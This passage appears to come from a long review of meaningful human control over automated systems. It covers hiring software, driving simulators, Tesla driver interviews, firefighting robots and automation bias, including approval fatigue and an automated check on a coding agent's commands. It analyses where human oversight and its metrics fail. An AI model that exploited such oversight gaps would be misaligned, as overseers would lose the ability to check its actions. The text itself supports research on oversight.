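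Each step in the hierarchy is a judgement that people can dispute. Someone else might decide that fairness requires different groups to pass at equal rates. That norm can conflict with giving the same answer the same score, such as when one group has had fewer chances to gain relevant experience. The hierarchy makes the employer's choice visible, but the employer still has to defend it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore want designers to document their deliberations, and the research behind them, in a form that others can read and check.

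### Explanations that remind people of their duties

An explanation can also make people aware of a duty when it arises. In an example from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a car recognises an accident, slows down and pulls off the road. It should then remind its driver of her duty to help any victims. Without the reminder, she might assume that the car had done all that was necessary by stopping safely.

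The notice about the pass mark in the value hierarchy has the same purpose. Before the head of recruitment confirms a mark of 70, she learns how many people it would have excluded. An annual training course would come too early to have this effect, and an end-of-round report too late.

The employer can prove that the notice appeared, but not that the operator read and understood it. People who see the same warning every day may dismiss it without reading it. A reason written by the operator is better evidence of awareness, although someone in a hurry can paste the same sentence each time. It therefore makes sense to reserve such notices for decisions that affect many people or are hard to reverse.

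### Many hands and many things

The log of the applicant's rejection lists three people, but others also contributed, including the managers who wrote the performance reviews. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* notes that in automated driving, responsibility and control may be spread across government, regulators, manufacturers and drivers. In such cases, known as the problem of many hands, each contributor may be able to say truthfully that the outcome would have been the same without her.

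A rule described by Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, deals with part of this problem. It gives each person a degree of responsibility of

1 / (N + 1),

where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make her own action decisive. Suppose three managers vote unanimously to buy the hiring software, and a majority is enough. None of their votes was decisive, since the purchase would have gone ahead with two. But if one colleague had voted against, each remaining vote in favour would have been decisive. N is therefore 1, and each manager's responsibility is 1/2. If the vote had been two to one, each of the two managers in favour would score 1.

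The rule avoids the conclusion that nobody is responsible for a unanimous decision. Its scores need not add up to 1, which seems right, because one person's guilt does not automatically reduce another's. However, if five managers voted unanimously, each would score only 1/3, so an organisation could dilute responsibility by enlarging its committees. Douer and Meyer's reservation is that the rule applies to a single event whose details are known, whereas a designer needs to estimate people's average contribution to uncertain future events.

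When several AI components, or sensors, processors and moving parts, influence each other, their contributions can be as hard to separate as those of people. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call this the problem of many things. Two Boeing 737 Max aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Calvert, Johnsen and George attribute the crashes to faulty sensors connected to a new automatic control system, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not know the system was installed. A separate log for each component could easily fail to show how such causes combine. Somebody has to be responsible for how the components work together, and the log should also record that person's decisions.

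To trace the connections between machine actions and responsible people, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest actor-network theory, a social science method for mapping relations between people and objects. A well-known study in this tradition examines the automatic door closer. The device shuts the door gently, so people no longer have to be considerate enough to do so themselves. An employer similarly delegates a moral task when it expects software to make its hiring fair. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not object to such delegation in itself, but they want people to decide on it deliberately and relate it to the moral operational design domain.

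### The cascade evaluation

Researchers have also tried to measure how well a system meets the tracing condition. One method comes from Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*. Santoni de Sio and colleagues explain how it works. Evaluators give each person involved a score from 0 to 5 at four stages:

- A: the exertion of operational control, such as steering and braking;
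- B: the involvement of a human being;
- C: that person's ability to understand and use the system;
- D: that person's ability to understand their moral responsibility for it.

At each stage, the evaluators take the highest score that anyone received. They compare it with the result of the previous stage and keep the lower of the two:

result at this stage = min(result at the previous stage, highest score at this stage).

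The result at stage D is the final score, so a strength at a later stage cannot make up for an earlier weakness. When the method's developers applied it to a car that either a person or software could drive, the results were 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5.

We can apply the method to George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo crash. These scores are illustrative, and other evaluators might choose different ones. Stage A gets 5, because McGee was accelerating and Autopilot was steering. He gets 4 for involvement, since he was in the driver's seat with his foot on the pedal but was reaching for his phone. He gets 2 for understanding, because he expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle. He knew he was responsible for driving safely, so he gets 4 at stage D. His final score is 2, and the weak point is his understanding of the car. A clearer display might have raised the score,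 but reminding him of his responsibility would not have.

Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, describe a similar pattern in three crashes from 2016 and 2018. They doubt that the drivers could properly appreciate what their cars could do or how quickly they could react themselves, but think the drivers could more easily appreciate that they might be held responsible.

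Adding a second person exposes a weakness in the scoring rule. An engineer might know exactly when the car will not brake but regard every crash as the driver's problem.

| Stage | McGee | Result for McGee alone | The imaginary engineer | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: operational control | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| B: human involvement | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| C: understanding of the system | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
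| D: understanding of responsibility | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The final score rises from 2 to 4, but neither person has both kinds of understanding, and the tracing condition requires at least one person who has both. The weapon whose programmers understand it and whose commanders accept responsibility for it would get a high score for the same reason, even though it fails the condition.

The evaluators could fix this by taking the lower of each person's scores for C and D, then using the highest result. McGee would get 2 and the engineer 1, so the final score would stay at 2.

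Even with this correction, the numbers depend on subjective ratings, and a 2 for technical understanding may be less serious than a 2 for moral understanding. Calvert calls the result "a tangible score" for the presence of meaningful human control, but it is more useful for finding the weakest stage than for comparing different systems.

### An information-theoretic measure

Douer and Meyer avoid subjective ratings by measuring how much of a system's output the machine's behaviour leaves undetermined. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Their measure of a person's causal responsibility for an output Z is

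Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation variables) / H(Z).

H(Z) is the total uncertainty about the output. The numerator is the uncertainty that remains once we know everything the machine has sensed, inferred and selected. In their model, whatever remains must come from the person. If the machine only makes a recommendation, Y, and the person makes the final decision, X, the formula becomes

Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X).

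The score is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the decision, and 1 if the two are independent.

Suppose that the hiring software recommends accepting half of the applicants and rejecting the other half. A reviewer follows 95 per cent of the recommendations of each kind. Her decisions then also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left once we know the recommendation is

H(X | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

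and her score is 0.29. If she follows 99 per cent, it falls to about 0.08. The score also depends on how the recommendations are divided. If the software recommends rejecting nine applicants in ten and she still follows 95 per cent of each kind, her score rises to 0.49, because there is less total uncertainty about her decisions.

Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a model of a weapon that classifies objects as targets or non-targets, with an operator who decides rationally. The operator's responsibility fell below 20 per cent if the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling the two apart, and was close to zero if the machine was more than three times as good. Responsibility rose when the operator and the designers weighed the possible mistakes very differently, because the operator had reason to rely less on the machine. If time pressure was ignored, it made no difference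 whether the operator had to approve each attack or could only stop it. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

The measure is seriously flawed as a test of meaningful control because random disagreement also raises the score. The table compares five reviewers whose software recommends accepting half of the applicants. In the first row, the software is wrong for 5 per cent of the applicants in each half.

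| How the reviewer decides | Score |
|---|---|
| She checks every file and rejects exactly those recommendations that are wrong | 0.29 |
| She rolls a 20-sided die and goes against the software whenever it shows 1 | 0.29 |
| She ignores the software and tosses a coin for each applicant | 1 |
| She always does the opposite of what the software recommends | 0 |
| She checks every file, but the software is always right | 0 |

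The careful reviewer and the one who uses a die get the same score, and the one who tosses a coin gets the highest score. In the last row, a conscientious reviewer scores no better than someone who approves everything without looking.

Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure causal contribution, not good judgement. The coin-tosser does determine who gets through. Their model of the weapon also assumes a rational, well-informed operator, who would have no reason to disagree at random. But the general formula does not require rationality, so an employer who applies it to records of real people would still face the problem. In a follow-up, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer describe the model as normative and ask whether it can also predict how people behave. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues think the approach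 could help in designing forward and backward links, but that its simplifying assumptions need more work. For example, it assumes that the person and the machine do not change over time, which excludes a reviewer who gradually stops checking.

A better test compares how often a reviewer rejects wrong recommendations with how often she rejects right ones. The careful reviewer rejects 100 per cent of the wrong recommendations and none of the right ones, while the one with the die rejects 5 per cent of each. To calculate these rates, the employer needs some files for which it already knows the right answer. It should not set a target for the entropy score alone, since a recruiter could meet it by disagreeing at random.

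### Whether a named person was in control

A log could list a name beside every decision even though the people named controlled very little. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties an organisation assigns to a person, from causal responsibility, that person's actual influence on the outcome. A person may have permission to override every recommendation and still have almost no effect on the results. Calvert, Johnsen and George argue that responsibility should not be attributed without prior control, and warn that responsibility assigned on paper may be unreasonable in practice.

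Property 3 answers part of this objection, since it requires the people named in the log to have ability and authority that match their responsibility. The objection also raises the question of what human control is for, because a named person serves some of its purposes much better than others.

| Purpose of human control | What naming a person achieves | What else is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Nothing directly | Evidence that the person's involvement reduces harm |
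| Responsibility | Somebody has to answer, provided the assignment is clear | Enough knowledge and power to make blame fair |
| Dignity | Little, if the person only approved the design | A person who considers the individual case |
| Consent and democratic participation | Those affected know whom to challenge | Information they can understand, and a way to change the result |
| Trust in an institution | Reassurance | Real control, if the trust is to be deserved |

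These purposes can also require people at different points in the process. An employer concerned with safety should put a person wherever tests show that she prevents the most mistakes, which may be during the software's development rather than at the final decision. Dignity may require that a person decide an applicant's case, even if the decision is no more accurate. An organisation that says only that its system is "under human control" can appear to meet all of these purposes when it meets only the easiest.

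Linking actions to people also requires identifying what each person controls. Developers control the training data and the inputs, the employer controls the pass mark, and legislators control whether employers may use such software. Applicants have some control over how they present themselves. But it may be that nobody controls the standard for a good candidate, because the software derived it from old performance reviews and nobody receives an explanation of the scores. The head of recruitment can sign for a pass mark of 70 without knowing what the 70 points measure. In that case, people have lost control of a value judgement, even if the log is complete.

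Tracing is designed to establish responsibility, and even for that purpose, naming someone is only a start. But it gives the person named a reason to ask for more control. If the head of recruitment knows that she will have to answer for the standard as well as the number, she has good reason not to sign until the developers can explain the standard. Whether her signature is evidence of control then depends largely on whether her employer would let her refuse.

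## Experiments that measure meaningful human control

Researchers used to assess control over automated systems mainly by analysing crashes and imagined cases. Since about 2020 they have also run experiments and interviews with people who use such systems. Some of these studies measure how much control people feel they have and others measure what people do, and the results do not always match.

### A simulator study of shared and traded control

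*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports a driving experiment that Ashwin George, Lucas Suryana and colleagues at Delft built around the four properties. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers. Each wore a virtual reality headset and drove nine times along 1.4 kilometres of a two-lane rural road. The car stayed at 50 kilometres per hour, and drivers had no pedals, only a steering wheel that could push back. On each drive they had to overtake slower vehicles with oncoming traffic in the other lane.

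The first drive was fully manual. Of the other eight, four used shared control, in which the driver and the automation steer together, and four used traded control, in which the automation stops steering when the driver applies enough force. Every automated drive included one silent failure, in which the car followed a pre-recorded path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. The researchers changed the motorcyclist's position from drive to drive so that participants could not learn where to expect him. They warned participants beforehand that the automation might cause collisions and told them to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

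After each automated drive, participants rated a set of statements from 1 to 10. The table lists the five that correspond to the properties. The differences between the two modes come from a second version of the study, which Suryana analysed with stricter statistical thresholds in his doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

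| What participants rated | Property | Shared control compared with traded control |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control | 3 | 1.0 point higher |
| The car understood my intentions | 2 | 0.4 points higher, which could be chance |
| I understood the car's behaviour | 2 | 0.9 points higher |
| We were working towards the same goal | 2 | 0.8 points higher |
| I felt responsible for the driving | 4 | 0.3 points higher, which could be chance |

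The researchers also measured what drivers did. They timed reactions from the moment the car began to turn towards the motorcyclist to the driver's first detectable response. They calculated conflict between driver and automation by multiplying their steering torques whenever the two steered in opposite directions with more than a minimal force. For example, if the driver steers right with 1.5 newton metres while the automation steers left with 1 newton metre, the conflict is 1.5.

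To relate the ratings to this behaviour, they fitted a statistical model for each statement. In simplified form:

rating = the driver's usual rating + effect of the control mode + sum of (slope × behaviour).

Each behaviour is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much it normally varies. A slope of −0.34 therefore means that, all else equal, the rating is about a third of a point lower when that behaviour is one standard deviation higher.

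Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations faster under shared control than under traded control. They also took over more often and used less peak force. Some of this difference may come from how the researchers defined the measures. Under shared control, a response began when the driver and the automation came into conflict, whereas under traded control it began when the driver gained authority over the steering. The researchers also counted takeovers differently in the two modes. A driver who always has her hands on a moving wheel can probably produce a small conflict more easily than a full takeover.

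The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between ratings and behaviour, and only one turned out as predicted. Drivers felt less understood by the car when the steering conflict was greater, with a slope of −0.34. In their comments, several also described a strong push against their intentions as a sign that the car had misunderstood them.

The number of takeovers did not reliably predict how responsible drivers felt, although the researchers had expected those who intervened more to feel more responsible. Ratings of responsibility were fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues infer that telling drivers about their responsibility before they started was enough to make them accept it, even where the system's limits may have reduced their ability to act on it. An organisation could therefore use a short instruction to create the awareness that Property 4 requires without giving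 people the ability that Property 3 requires.

### The gap between felt and actual control

The car in this experiment followed the same kind of fixed path with the same settings for every driver, and nothing a driver did could change its planned path. Drivers still felt more understood when the car's steering did not oppose theirs. Their ratings reflected how well a fixed design happened to match their expectations, rather than any understanding by the car.

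George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by tuning the steering carefully, without making the car more intelligent or adaptive. This is useful for making a car pleasant to drive, but it is a serious problem for testing Property 2 with a questionnaire. A manufacturer could soften the steering and get better ratings for understanding, even though the car was just as likely to fail to detect a motorcyclist and its representation of the road was no more compatible with the driver's.

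Felt control was also a poor guide to how quickly drivers reacted to the danger. Drivers who reacted later tended to feel more in control (slope 0.24), the opposite of what the researchers expected. A driver who reacts late has less time to avoid the motorcyclist, so she objectively has less control over the outcome.

The researchers considered two explanations for the link between late reactions and higher ratings of control. The first is that drivers who feel in control may become complacent and so react late. The researchers doubted this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. But their model separates the effects of control mode and reaction time, so drivers could still have become complacent within each mode. The second explanation is that a late reaction requires a larger correction, and people may feel more in control when they make a large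 movement with an obvious effect. An early, gentle correction is the better response, but it may feel like doing very little.

The finding about reaction time is less certain than the one about conflict. Its p-value, the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong by chance if none existed, was 0.014, which is below the usual limit of 0.05. But testing many predictions at once makes it more likely that some will appear to hold by luck, so Suryana divided the limit by the number of predictions about each rating. There were five about felt control, which lowers the limit to 0.01. Of the two findings, only the one about conflict, with a p-value of 0.001, meets this stricter limit.

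The fixed controller shows that people can feel understood by a machine that cannot respond to them, so the case for separating felt from actual control does not depend on the reaction times. If drivers whom others blame for unavoidable crashes also feel responsible, their testimony will seem to confirm that the blame is fair.

Questionnaires are still useful because some of the properties' requirements concern a person's state of mind. Asking a person whether she knew she was responsible is a sensible way to test the forward link in Property 4, but her answer is much weaker evidence that she could have changed the outcome.

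### How much weight the study can bear

George and colleagues present their results as preliminary evidence for a method of evaluation, and do not claim that the results hold for drivers in general. The participants were young and similar in background, many had little experience of automated cars, and none faced physical danger. Both shared and traded control were deliberately simple, and the traded version gave no audible warning or request to take over. A better version of traded control might have narrowed the gap between the two modes.

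The study also tested only parts of the properties. The researchers gave both modes the same moral operational design domain and asked no questions about Property 1. They used a single question to assess the ability and authority in Property 3, and did not measure the driver's workload or awareness of the traffic. For Property 4, they asked about felt responsibility but did not test whether an investigator could trace the car's behaviour to the people who had programmed it.

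Limited agreement between researchers also weakens the analysis of drivers' written comments. Two researchers independently judged whether each of 57 factors, such as abrupt takeovers, was present in the comments. They agreed on 38, or 67 per cent. Because both marked most factors as present, they would have agreed on about 72 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore negative (−0.20). The researchers preferred a measure less sensitive to such lopsided marking, which gave 0.54. They settled their differences by discussion and ended with 47 factors.

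One driver felt less responsible under traded control because the wheel could operate by itself, and another felt less responsible under shared control because the wheel forced certain moves. Apparently, both too little and too much involvement by the machine can weaken a person's sense that the driving is hers. But we cannot tell how common either reaction is from a list of factors with such low agreement.

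### Moral decisions in human-robot teams

A driver avoiding a motorcyclist faces a practical problem with an obvious right answer. Other researchers have studied teams in which people and machines divide morally difficult decisions.

In an early experiment, *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) asked health care professionals to work with an artificial agent on a simulated triage task. Together they had to decide how to treat patients with too little time and too few resources to follow every medical guideline. The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work, each giving the agent a different degree of autonomy. The professionals felt in control of whether the team acted morally when they could quickly see the consequences, but felt less control and less responsibility when the consequences came much later.

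In the hiring example, a recruiter may have full authority to reverse a rejection, but she will probably never learn what became of the applicant. If people feel responsible mainly for results they can see, she may feel little responsibility for the decisions that do the most harm. The employer could counter this by regularly showing her the later careers of some applicants whom the software rejected.

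In the triage study, the professionals also made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, but described them as useful in interviews afterwards. Time pressure or too much trust in the agent may explain this. A designer who relied only on the interviews would have overestimated how much the explanations contributed to control.

Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, looked for a way to measure control in such teams. They considered a robot that estimates how morally sensitive each decision is, gives the sensitive ones to a person and makes the rest itself. For example, a person might decide whom to rescue first while the robot decides which route to search. They held a focus group with five experts and analysed the discussion for common themes, but had not yet run an experiment.

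The experts thought that researchers could usefully put numbers on the traceability of the robot's actions to people, and they discussed adapting the cascade method of scoring. They regarded a person's awareness of the situation and her performance as objective signs of it. But a good outcome was not enough for them, because a team might rescue everyone through luck. Researchers also needed to know the reasons behind the outcome. Verhagen and colleagues therefore proposed a method in three parts:

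- During a simulation, researchers measure what the person notices and how she responds.
- Afterwards, she answers questions about her control and responsibility.
- In an interview, she explains why the team acted as it did and how its design could improve.

They then tested a related design with 72 people in simulated fires. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, varied two things. The agent was either more or less autonomous, and when it assigned a decision to itself or to the person it gave one of three kinds of information:

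| What the agent explained | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | "I will make this decision" |
| Which features of the situation counted, and how much | The number of victims mattered most, followed by the spread of the fire |
| What might happen as a result | Sending in a firefighter could save a victim but could injure the firefighter |

Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent and agreed with it more. Meaningful human control was also higher with that agent. When the agent explained the possible consequences, participants disagreed with its allocation more often and took back more decisions, especially in morally sensitive situations.

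Taking a decision back is better evidence of responsibility than a rating, because the person has to act and then make the decision herself. The explanations that changed behaviour here described who might be hurt, which gives some support to the reminders proposed under Property 4, such as the notice about the pass mark.

This does not mean that people should always make more of the decisions. Someone who reads a vivid description of what could go wrong may intervene where the agent would have chosen better. A full test would compare the quality of the decisions people took back with the quality of those they left to the agent. People also prefer a less autonomous agent partly because they want to be involved, and they may want this even when it does not improve the outcome.

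Verhagen's (2026) dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, brings this work together and reports another simulation. In it, the way people and agents depended on each other affected how accurately people adjusted their trust, and there were early signs that acting jointly helped. This is relevant to Property 2 because a person who works alongside a machine can learn its limits from experience as well as from explanations.

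The dissertation also moves from simulated agents to a real robot. Firefighters often steer robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. Verhagen designed a system in which the robot proposes its next destination, explains the proposal and drives there itself. He evaluated it through direct use and through videos that firefighting experts and other people judged. The person no longer steers each turn but keeps some control over where the robot goes.

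### What Tesla drivers reported

Simulations let researchers decide what goes wrong and when. Suryana and his colleagues studied control on real roads by analysing earlier interviews with 103 people in North America who used Tesla's driver assistance, including FSD Beta, an early version of its "Full Self-Driving" software. They excluded four interviews because of quality and translation problems.

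Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, examined tracking. They searched the transcripts for passages in which a driver mentioned a task such as braking within about 20 words of a term for safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver had reason to want. Adding up their figures for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane gives these totals:

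| How the driver felt | The car tracked the driver's reasons | The car did not track them |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 passages | 13 passages |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

Drivers' feeling of danger was a reliable sign that the car had failed to do what they wanted. Their feeling of safety was less reliable, since about a quarter of the passages in which drivers felt safe described a failure. One driver said that the car sometimes did not slow down soon enough for a stop sign, so he braked himself, but that he had never felt unsafe. He felt safe because he could easily take over. His confidence was in his own ability and authority (Property 3), and it would disappear in a situation that left him no time to brake.

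Feelings and tracking matched closely partly because the researchers took both from the same passages. A driver's complaint that the car braked badly would often be evidence of both a tracking failure and a bad feeling.

Some of their classifications also depend on what counts as a reason. One driver was impressed when the car moved into a lane that looked slower but turned out to be faster. The researchers counted this as a failure to track his reasons because he did not expect the move. On Veluwenkamp's account, the car tracked his normative reasons better than he did, since he wanted to save time and the new lane was faster.

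Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) returned to the same interviews in a longer study, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, which compared drivers' accounts of four safety features with Tesla's descriptions of them. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring usually worked as described and made drivers feel safe. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver said the car had braked for a vehicle he had not seen, while others complained of "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist.

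Sometimes a feature worked as the manufacturer described but not as the driver expected. For example, a car could keep to its lane and still pass uncomfortably close to parked vehicles. When a feature failed to work as described, no driver felt good about it. The 13 passages in the earlier study seem to conflict with this finding because the two studies used different standards. In 2024 the researchers asked whether the car did what its driver expected, and in 2025 they asked whether a specific feature did what Tesla said it would. Measuring tracking therefore requires first choosing whose reasons count.

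The 2025 study also examined tracing. Thirty-nine drivers said they kept both hands on the wheel, and 13 said they kept one hand on it. Nineteen agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility. One expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot for a crash. But drivers also said they were less attentive and less ready to intervene with Autopilot on the highway than with FSD Beta, which they trusted less. One rested his hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car prompted him.

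Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. Their evidence that drivers' attention lapses is persuasive, since drivers had little reason to invent behaviour that breaks the rules. However, the researchers chose the driver as the responsible person because Tesla assigns drivers that role, and they took their criteria from Tesla's instructions. Their test can therefore identify drivers who do not fulfil the role. But a driver who holds the wheel, stays alert and accepts the blame would pass even if her car gave her too little time to prevent a crash, so the test cannot show that the role is fair.

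Suryana goes further in a proposition attached to his dissertation, arguing that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to keep them continuously perceiving the situation as potentially hazardous. The interviews give this some support, but drivers in the simulator study rated their responsibility highly after a simple instruction, which is a reason to doubt that it is the only way. Their drives lasted under two minutes, though, and the instruction might well lose its effect over months of uneventful commuting. If Suryana is right, making a car more reliable will tend to weaken the human supervision that its safety still depends on.

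### What each method can show

The three main methods have different blind spots, which is why the proposal for firefighting teams combines them.

| Method | What it shows well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | Whether people feel in control and know that they are responsible | Whether they could have changed the outcome |
| Behavioural measures | When and how strongly people intervened, and how close they came to harm | What they understood and why they acted |
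| Interviews | People's expectations, reasons and ways of getting around the rules | How often something happens, and what the machine really did |

Suryana concludes that data from the vehicle can show aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing. The conclusion about tracing is right, since no steering signal records whether a driver considers herself responsible. But the data are limited evidence of tracking too, because conflict in the steering shows that the driver and the car were steering differently, not which action was supported by better reasons. In the simulator, the researchers knew that the driver was right because they had programmed the car to hit the motorcyclist. On a real road, the same signal could come from a driver resisting a car that was avoiding someone she had not seen.

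Most of what the four properties require remains unmeasured. None of these studies tests Property 1. The closest work is a set of interviews in Suryana's dissertation, in which experts discussed how an automated car should overtake a cyclist. They gave the highest priority to the safety of vulnerable road users and allowed some flexibility about traffic rules. Their views help designers write a moral operational design domain, but the interviews do not show whether a car would stay within it or whether having one gives people more control.

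For Property 2, the simulator study measured whether drivers and the car seemed to understand each other. Researchers could test whether their representations were actually compatible by stopping the simulator at random moments, asking the driver what the car has detected and what it will do next, and comparing her answers with the car's data. For Property 3, researchers have measured reactions in emergencies, but not whether an employee has the authority to stop a system that her employer wants to keep running.

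The backward link in Property 4 is also untested, although a test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give outside investigators a sample of past outcomes, such as 50 rejected applications, and record how many the investigators can trace to particular human decisions and how long it takes. The researchers would have to do this in a working organisation, because a driving simulator has no managers, suppliers or records to investigate.

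## Why an operator cannot secure control alone

Employers and regulators often rely on the recruiter who uses hiring software to keep it under human control. But she can supply only some of the powers, knowledge and abilities she needs to do that. Before she starts work, other people have decided what the software scores, how many of its decisions she must review and what happens when she disagrees with one.

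### What an effective overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if she meets four conditions. They assume the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk.

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that nobody considers.
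- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Her knowledge need not be perfect.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the actions open to her and carry it out. Someone who has hardly slept may lack self-control, and so may someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly. A racist who reviews university applications could meet the other three conditions and use his position to overrule the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

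On this account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible. The idea of self-control comes from Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. How much of each condition an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone who oversees a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool for ranking university applicants may only need permission to disregard the ranking and report the problem.

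The table applies the conditions to the recruiter.

| Condition | What she can contribute | What other people have already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Willingness to overrule the software | Whether she can reverse a rejection, and whether the applicant hears of it first |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of the job, and careful reading | What her screen shows, how long she has for each file, and whether she ever learns how her decisions turned out |
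| Self-control | Arriving rested and sober | The length and monotony of her shift |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to treat applicants fairly | Whether her other duties conflict with that wish |

An operator's diligence cannot make up for someone else's bad decision. However carefully the recruiter reads, she cannot stop rejections that the software has already sent out, or tell from a score alone that a stammer lowered it. Her intentions also depend on other people. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable, the manager cannot do both.

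An operator can refuse to work under such conditions, but refusing gives her control only if her employer then changes them.

Sterz and colleagues' conditions describe one person, whereas the four properties describe a whole human-AI system and the human decisions behind it. The recruiter could meet all four conditions for every file she reads even if her employer has not defined a moral operational design domain and has no record of who chose the training data. The system would then lack Property 1 and the backward link in Property 4, and she could not supply either by reviewing files well.

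The operator also cannot see some risks from her position. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, and from compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects an error in one patient's report, while a system designer watches for a gradual decline in the software's performance. The radiologist could do her job perfectly and still miss the decline, because no single scan can show that errors have risen by a few per thousand.

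### Fading attention and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Researchers first studied it in aviation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 1999 study in which flight crews followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

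The bias is partly reasonable. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is most likely when a system works well, because people then have good reason to attend to other tasks. If nothing goes wrong for a long time, they may develop "learned carelessness" and stop checking even when they should.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps on their own, are particularly demanding of people's attention. Anthropic's Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software for programmers, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode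 that skips them altogether.

An approval rate of 97 per cent does not prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. To test how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

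Anthropic used this study to justify making auto mode the default, but does not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands. The testers were also working on code that was not theirs, so mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files may be more careful. Low stakes do not explain the decline during sessions as well, because the testers had just as little at stake at the start. However, those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who approved most quickly.

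Doctors have much more at stake in their work, but they also follow bad advice. Between June and August 2025, researchers asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70 per cent did, according to the medical digest NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the group with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the gap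 in those cases would be about 28 points.

The trial gave both groups AI advice, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, described in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests that it is. Incorrect recommendations made the participants less accurate than they were without AI.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced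 readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. An alert reader would probably have noticed 12 errors in 40 suggestions, yet even the very experienced readers misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

### Two experiments on biased hiring advice

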